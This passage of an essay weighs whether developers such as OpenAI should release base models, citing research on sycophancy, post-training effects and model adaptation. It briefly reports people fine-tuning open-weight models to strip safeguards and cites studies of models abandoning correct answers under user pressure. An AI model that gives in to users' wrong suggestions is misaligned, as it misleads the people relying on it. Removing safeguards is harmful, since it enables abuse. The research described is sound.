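The second kind of person is much more common. In the second edition of their report on AI safety, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open model's safeguards. They also say that takedowns of harmful models by hosting sites are a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, even though determined ones can find copies elsewhere. Withholding the base model could deter casual users in the same way.

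However, once one skilled person uploads the result, as Morris did with gpt-oss-20b-base, a casual user only needs to download it. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that people had fine-tuned many open-weight models to disable their safeguards or perform harmful tasks.

According to the same report, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This supports the view that the convenience of ready-made models matters, and that there is some benefit in having one fewer model without safeguards. But other people modified these generators after the original release, which also shows how little control a developer has.

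Developers can't recall published weights, so withholding the base model also lets a developer see how people use the post-trained model before deciding whether to publish the base. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages partly for this reason. Waiting is most useful when the developer has planned what to look for and when to decide.

### Base models that are already public

If OpenAI withholds its base model, an attacker can use another developer's. When gpt-oss came out, DeepSeek had already published the base model behind its R1 reasoning models. One of those R1 models came within a few points of the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b in SecureBio's biology tests. DeepSeek's base is far larger than gpt-oss and needs much more hardware, but smaller base models, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, were also available.

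OpenAI's base model might be a worse choice than these for biology, because OpenAI filtered its pretraining data. Outsiders can't easily tell whether DeepSeek did the same.

A release's marginal risk is the danger it adds to what is already available. Publishing the gpt-oss base models in August 2025 would probably have added very little. But if every developer reasons this way, total risk can still grow a great deal, because small increases can add up over successive releases, as Bengio and colleagues warn. For the same reason, Wallace and colleagues say that developers should also consider the absolute level of risk.

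This is a strong reason for caution about releasing more capable open models, but a weaker reason for withholding only their base models. If every developer withheld its base models but kept releasing post-trained ones, attackers would still have the models that are better at following instructions and using tools, and could train away their refusals.

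## Research that needs the original checkpoint

A researcher who wants to know what post-training did to gpt-oss needs the checkpoint that OpenAI's post-training started from. Unlike an attacker, the researcher can't use another developer's base model instead.

### Comparing a model before and after post-training

To measure the effects of post-training, researchers usually run the same test under matching conditions on a base model and its post-trained version, so any difference comes from post-training. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of whether post-training makes models invent references, excludes closed models from this comparison because outsiders only see them after post-training and can't separate its effects from everything else about the model. The study instead uses three series of checkpoints built on Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, where the base and every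 later stage are public.

The method can show whether post-training created a behaviour or only strengthened it. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers correctly until the user suggests a wrong answer. They looked for the attention heads responsible. Attention heads are the parts of each layer that carry information between positions in the text. The researchers ran each question with and without the user's opinion, then copied one head's output from the run without the opinion into the run with it. If that head carried the opinion, the model's preference moved back towards the correct answer. A score of 0 means no movement, and 1 means a full return.

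They found one group of heads in the earlier layers that carries the user's opinion, and another in the later layers that retrieves the answer whether or not the user has given an opinion. They then repeated the test on the base model:

| | Early heads (user's opinion) | Late heads (answer retrieval) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the top ten of both models | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation between the two models | 0.68 | 0.96 |
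| Average effect of the strongest ten, instruct model | 0.116 | 0.118 |
| Average effect of the same heads, base model | 0.051 | 0.117 |

The base model already had most of this mechanism. Post-training roughly doubled the effect of the heads that carry the opinion and left the others unchanged. Choosing the ten heads that are strongest in the instruct model exaggerates the difference somewhat, but selection alone does not explain the doubling. Chen and colleagues also report a regression slope of 1.33 across all the early heads, which, with a correlation of 0.68, means that the effects are spread about twice as widely in the instruct model.

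The difference in prompts is a bigger concern. A base model has no chat template, and before post-training, "I" and "you" don't reliably refer to the model and the user. The team therefore replaced "I believe the answer is (B)" with "The answer is (B)" for both models, but still used the chat template for the instruct model. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* warns that this kind of comparison mixes the effects of post-training with those of the template, and suggests giving the base model a few worked examples in a matching format. The template may explain part of the doubling, although it evidently didn't affect the late heads.

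Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, used the same method to study backup components, which often seem to compensate when researchers disable an important part of a model. In instruct models from four families, they found one or two neurons that carry just over half of the model's judgment on whether a statement is true. Some other neurons normally push slightly against that judgment. When the researchers reversed the main neurons' signal and then amplified the reversal, these other neurons began to support the correct answer.

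The base models already had these backups before post-training. All 16 components that Ahmad and colleagues feature, four per family, behaved this way in both the base and instruct versions. One neuron's contribution in Gemma 2 9B went from −2.20 to +3.97 in the instruct model and from −1.02 to +3.79 in the base model. In Mistral 7B, the backups restored about a quarter of the lost signal in the base model but only 8% to 11% in the instruct model, whose judgments were much stronger to begin with.

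Other features of a model come mainly from post-training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) tracks which questions make a model give in most to a user. In three model lineages, pretraining checkpoints were almost no help in predicting which questions these would be in the finished model, scoring at most 0.15 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Together with Chen and colleagues' result, this suggests that pretraining creates the mechanism for agreeing with the user, and post-training largely determines when the model uses it.

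### Why a recovered model is a bad control

It is tempting to run these comparisons on gpt-oss with Morris's gpt-oss-20b-base in place of the missing checkpoint. But if $\Delta$ is the change made by post-training and $F$ is the change made by recovery fine-tuning, then

$$W_{\text{recovered}} = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta + F.$$

The recovered model differs from the released gpt-oss only by $F$, the change produced by brief training on web pages. Comparing the two models therefore shows the effect of that training, but the researcher wanted to know the effect of OpenAI's post-training.

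Suppose Llama's base model were secret, and Chen and colleagues had measured an average effect of 0.09 (an invented figure) for the early heads in a recovered version. The true base might also have had 0.09, if the recovery worked perfectly. It might have had 0.05, if the recovery undid only part of the change. Or it might have had 0.116 all along, if the web pages weakened heads that post-training never touched. The measurement is consistent with all three possibilities, which differ on whether post-training made the model more sycophantic.

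The lack of a released base model has already limited one study of gpt-oss-120b, Miyashita's *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026). Miyashita examined the output layer of several models, the matrix that turns a model's internal state into a score for each token. Breaking this matrix into its main directions shows which tokens the model groups together. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, some groups contained vocabulary that Miyashita considered too offensive to print. These groups appeared in both the base and instruct versions, so they came from pretraining.

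In gpt-oss-120b, the method picked out a well-known "glitch token", a Chinese phrase about plants, and a group that oddly combined "auditor" with fragments such as "imperson" and "sabot". Miyashita could not check whether these date from pretraining, because OpenAI has not released the base model.

Using a recovered model would have been misleading here. According to both his description and his parameter count, Morris's fine-tuning of gpt-oss-20b didn't change the output layer. Anyone who compared that layer in gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-20b-base would find no difference, and might conclude that OpenAI's post-training hadn't changed it either.

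Recovered models could still be useful as estimates if they passed a test like the one proposed for Olmo 3. If Morris's method brought the effect of the early heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct down from 0.116 to about 0.051, and similar tests worked in other families, a recovered gpt-oss would give a reasonable estimate of that one quantity. Researchers would have to repeat the tests for every other quantity they wanted to estimate.

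### Subtracting one model from another

Someone with both checkpoints can also subtract the base weights from the instruct weights to isolate the change that post-training made, then add that change to a different model. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, used this to build an assistant that writes more varied stories. They first trained the base model on 18 million tokens of fiction. This changed its weights by some amount $N$, but the model still couldn't follow instructions, so they added the instruction training back:

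$$\Delta = W_{\text{instruct}} - W_{\text{base}}, \qquad W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{base}} + N + s\Delta.$$

The scaling factor $s$ is between 0 and 1. As an invented example, suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model and 0.56 in the instruct model, and training on fiction lowers the base value to 0.47. Then $\Delta$ is 0.06, and the new weight is 0.53 if $s$ is 1 or 0.50 if $s$ is 0.5. A higher $s$ restores more of the ability to follow instructions but may lose some of the variety gained from the fiction.

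The researchers then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded a set of stories for differing in genre, style, tone and characters' names, as long as each story was good enough. On Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the whole procedure raised measures of variety by more than 9% on average compared with other methods, without making the models worse at following instructions. That figure covers both stages, so it doesn't show how much the subtraction contributed.

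With a recovered model in place of the base, the subtraction gives $-F$, which is just the recovery step in reverse. Training the recovered model on fiction and then adding $-F$ produces

$$(W_{\text{base}} + \Delta + F + N) - F = W_{\text{released}} + N.$$

The result is the released assistant plus whatever the recovered model learned from the fiction. This might be a good way to teach gpt-oss to write, since the model trains while continuing text instead of answering it. But the subtraction has not isolated any of OpenAI's instruction training, so adding $-F$ to some other model would not make that model an assistant.

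### Training a different assistant from the same base

A public base also lets other groups replace the developer's post-training with their own. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) compares seven published models derived from Llama 3.1 8B by five separate efforts. Meta made one of the models, and the others include a reasoning model from DeepSeek and the Tülu 3 series from the Allen Institute.

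Some groups start reinforcement learning directly from a base model, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero, and researchers can compare several such runs. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compares independent runs from the same base and finds that they tend to improve on the same problems. The gains in one run correlated with those in another at 0.52 for one base model and 0.34 for a second. Both gains were measured from the same starting score, so any error in that score inflates the correlation. When each run's starting score came from separate samples of the base model, the correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28, still better than any prediction from the base model alone. Researchers need the base model to measure the starting scores from which these gains are calculated.

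A group choosing a base model has to examine it closely, because its score on the final task reveals very little. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) reports that five of six base models, including both DeepSeek V4 bases, solved none of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, while their post-trained counterparts solved between 39% and 81%. The sixth, the base of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, solved 20%, but its post-trained version ranked only fourth. This base probably did better than the others because its training had already included text formatted like an agent's work, which is another sign that the meaning of "base" has become blurred.

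### Building on gpt-oss without a base

The Swallow Project adapts open models to Japanese. Its researchers at the Institute of Science Tokyo and AIST, a Japanese national research institute, wanted to add Japanese knowledge to both gpt-oss models through further pretraining. According to the project's *GPT-OSS Swallow* (2026), they started from the post-trained models because OpenAI provides no checkpoint from before post-training.

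In *継続事前学習による推論型大規模言語モデルの構築*, a set of slides on the project, Okazaki warns that plain further pretraining turns gpt-oss and Qwen3 back into models that don't reason, with a large drop in performance. To prevent this, the team devoted 15% of the training mix, or about 60 billion of 400 billion tokens, to instruction examples with worked reasoning generated by gpt-oss-120b.

Even a team starting from a true base might have added much of the same data. Okazaki also reports that models not trained on worked reasoning until supervised fine-tuning got stuck repeating the same thoughts on 10% to 40% of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and that including it earlier made the reasoning more stable.

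After further pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the 20B model gained 13.0 points on a test of knowledge about Japan and 23.3 points on AIME. The 120B model gained 11.4 and 15.0 points on the same tests, but lost 8.6 points on the English version of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The Swallow Project has not found the cause, but suspects that the way it ran the test may be partly responsible.

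The Swallow Project could start from the public base model for Qwen3 8B. According to a project developer's page, one of its aims was to show that its own post-training could match Qwen's, and Okazaki reports that it did. Nobody can make that comparison for gpt-oss, because OpenAI has not released the base model and any new post-training builds on OpenAI's.

Groups that mainly want a useful model don't always choose the base, even when they can. Keeping the developer's post-training saves a great deal of work. The Swallow Project's slides list "8B Base" but just "30B-A3B" among its Qwen3 starting points, which suggests that it used the post-trained 30B-A3B although the base was public. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), a project for Southeast Asian languages, built on two of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models. Judging by the file names, it started from the base version of the smaller model and the post-trained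 version of the larger one.

### Depending on someone else's releases

A group that builds on another developer's checkpoints depends on that developer's future decisions. In *Project Greenhouse*, a University of Waterloo project, Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) warn that developers may stop releasing improved checkpoints or change the licence, which could leave a group that relies on fine-tuning each new release at a "dead end". For example, a team that built on Qwen's Qwen3 base models would find no base models in the Qwen3.6 collection. The team could keep using the older checkpoints, but these would gradually fall behind newer models.

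The Waterloo researchers don't think publishing base weights would solve the problem, because anyone who wants to change the pretraining data, the training objective or the architecture also needs the original data and code. They also argue that students learn less from a finished checkpoint, because it hides decisions such as how the developer chose the data. So they pretrained a small model from scratch just to reorder search results, using a handful of GPUs for most of the experiments. They acknowledge that a university can't compete with large companies on general-purpose models this way, so most groups that want a strong general model will still need someone else's weights.

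### Whether another family's base will do

For many research questions, the missing gpt-oss base hardly matters. Oh and colleagues measured the downsides of post-training on 14 pairs of models from four families, and adding gpt-oss would have made only a small difference. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), which tests models' knowledge of real-world statistics, compares base and instruct versions of every model it covers except Microsoft's Phi-4. It reports that Microsoft withheld that base over safety concerns. The other models were enough to show that instruction tuning usually left this knowledge intact or improved it.

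Sometimes an unrelated base model is the better choice. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) uses davinci-002, an old OpenAI base model, because newer ones may have trained on text written by other models. It compares davinci-002 to "pre-nuclear steel", made before atomic tests contaminated the world's supply. If OpenAI pretrained gpt-oss largely on synthetic text, the gpt-oss base model would be a poor substitute for this purpose.

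Other model families are much less useful for answering questions about gpt-oss itself, because their results often differ. Miyashita found that post-training left Gemma's output layer virtually unchanged but substantially reorganised Qwen's, so researchers would make opposite predictions about gpt-oss depending on which family they used. Chen and colleagues found similarly large differences in behaviour. When a user asked "Are you sure?", Llama abandoned a correct answer on 38.6% of questions, Mistral on 10.7% and Gemma on 0.8%.

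The model gpt-oss-120b invented a career for a well-known blogger. To find out whether post-training caused this, a researcher could give its base model the opening of a short biography of the blogger and see how it continued. A Qwen or Llama base model would reflect only Alibaba's or Meta's data.
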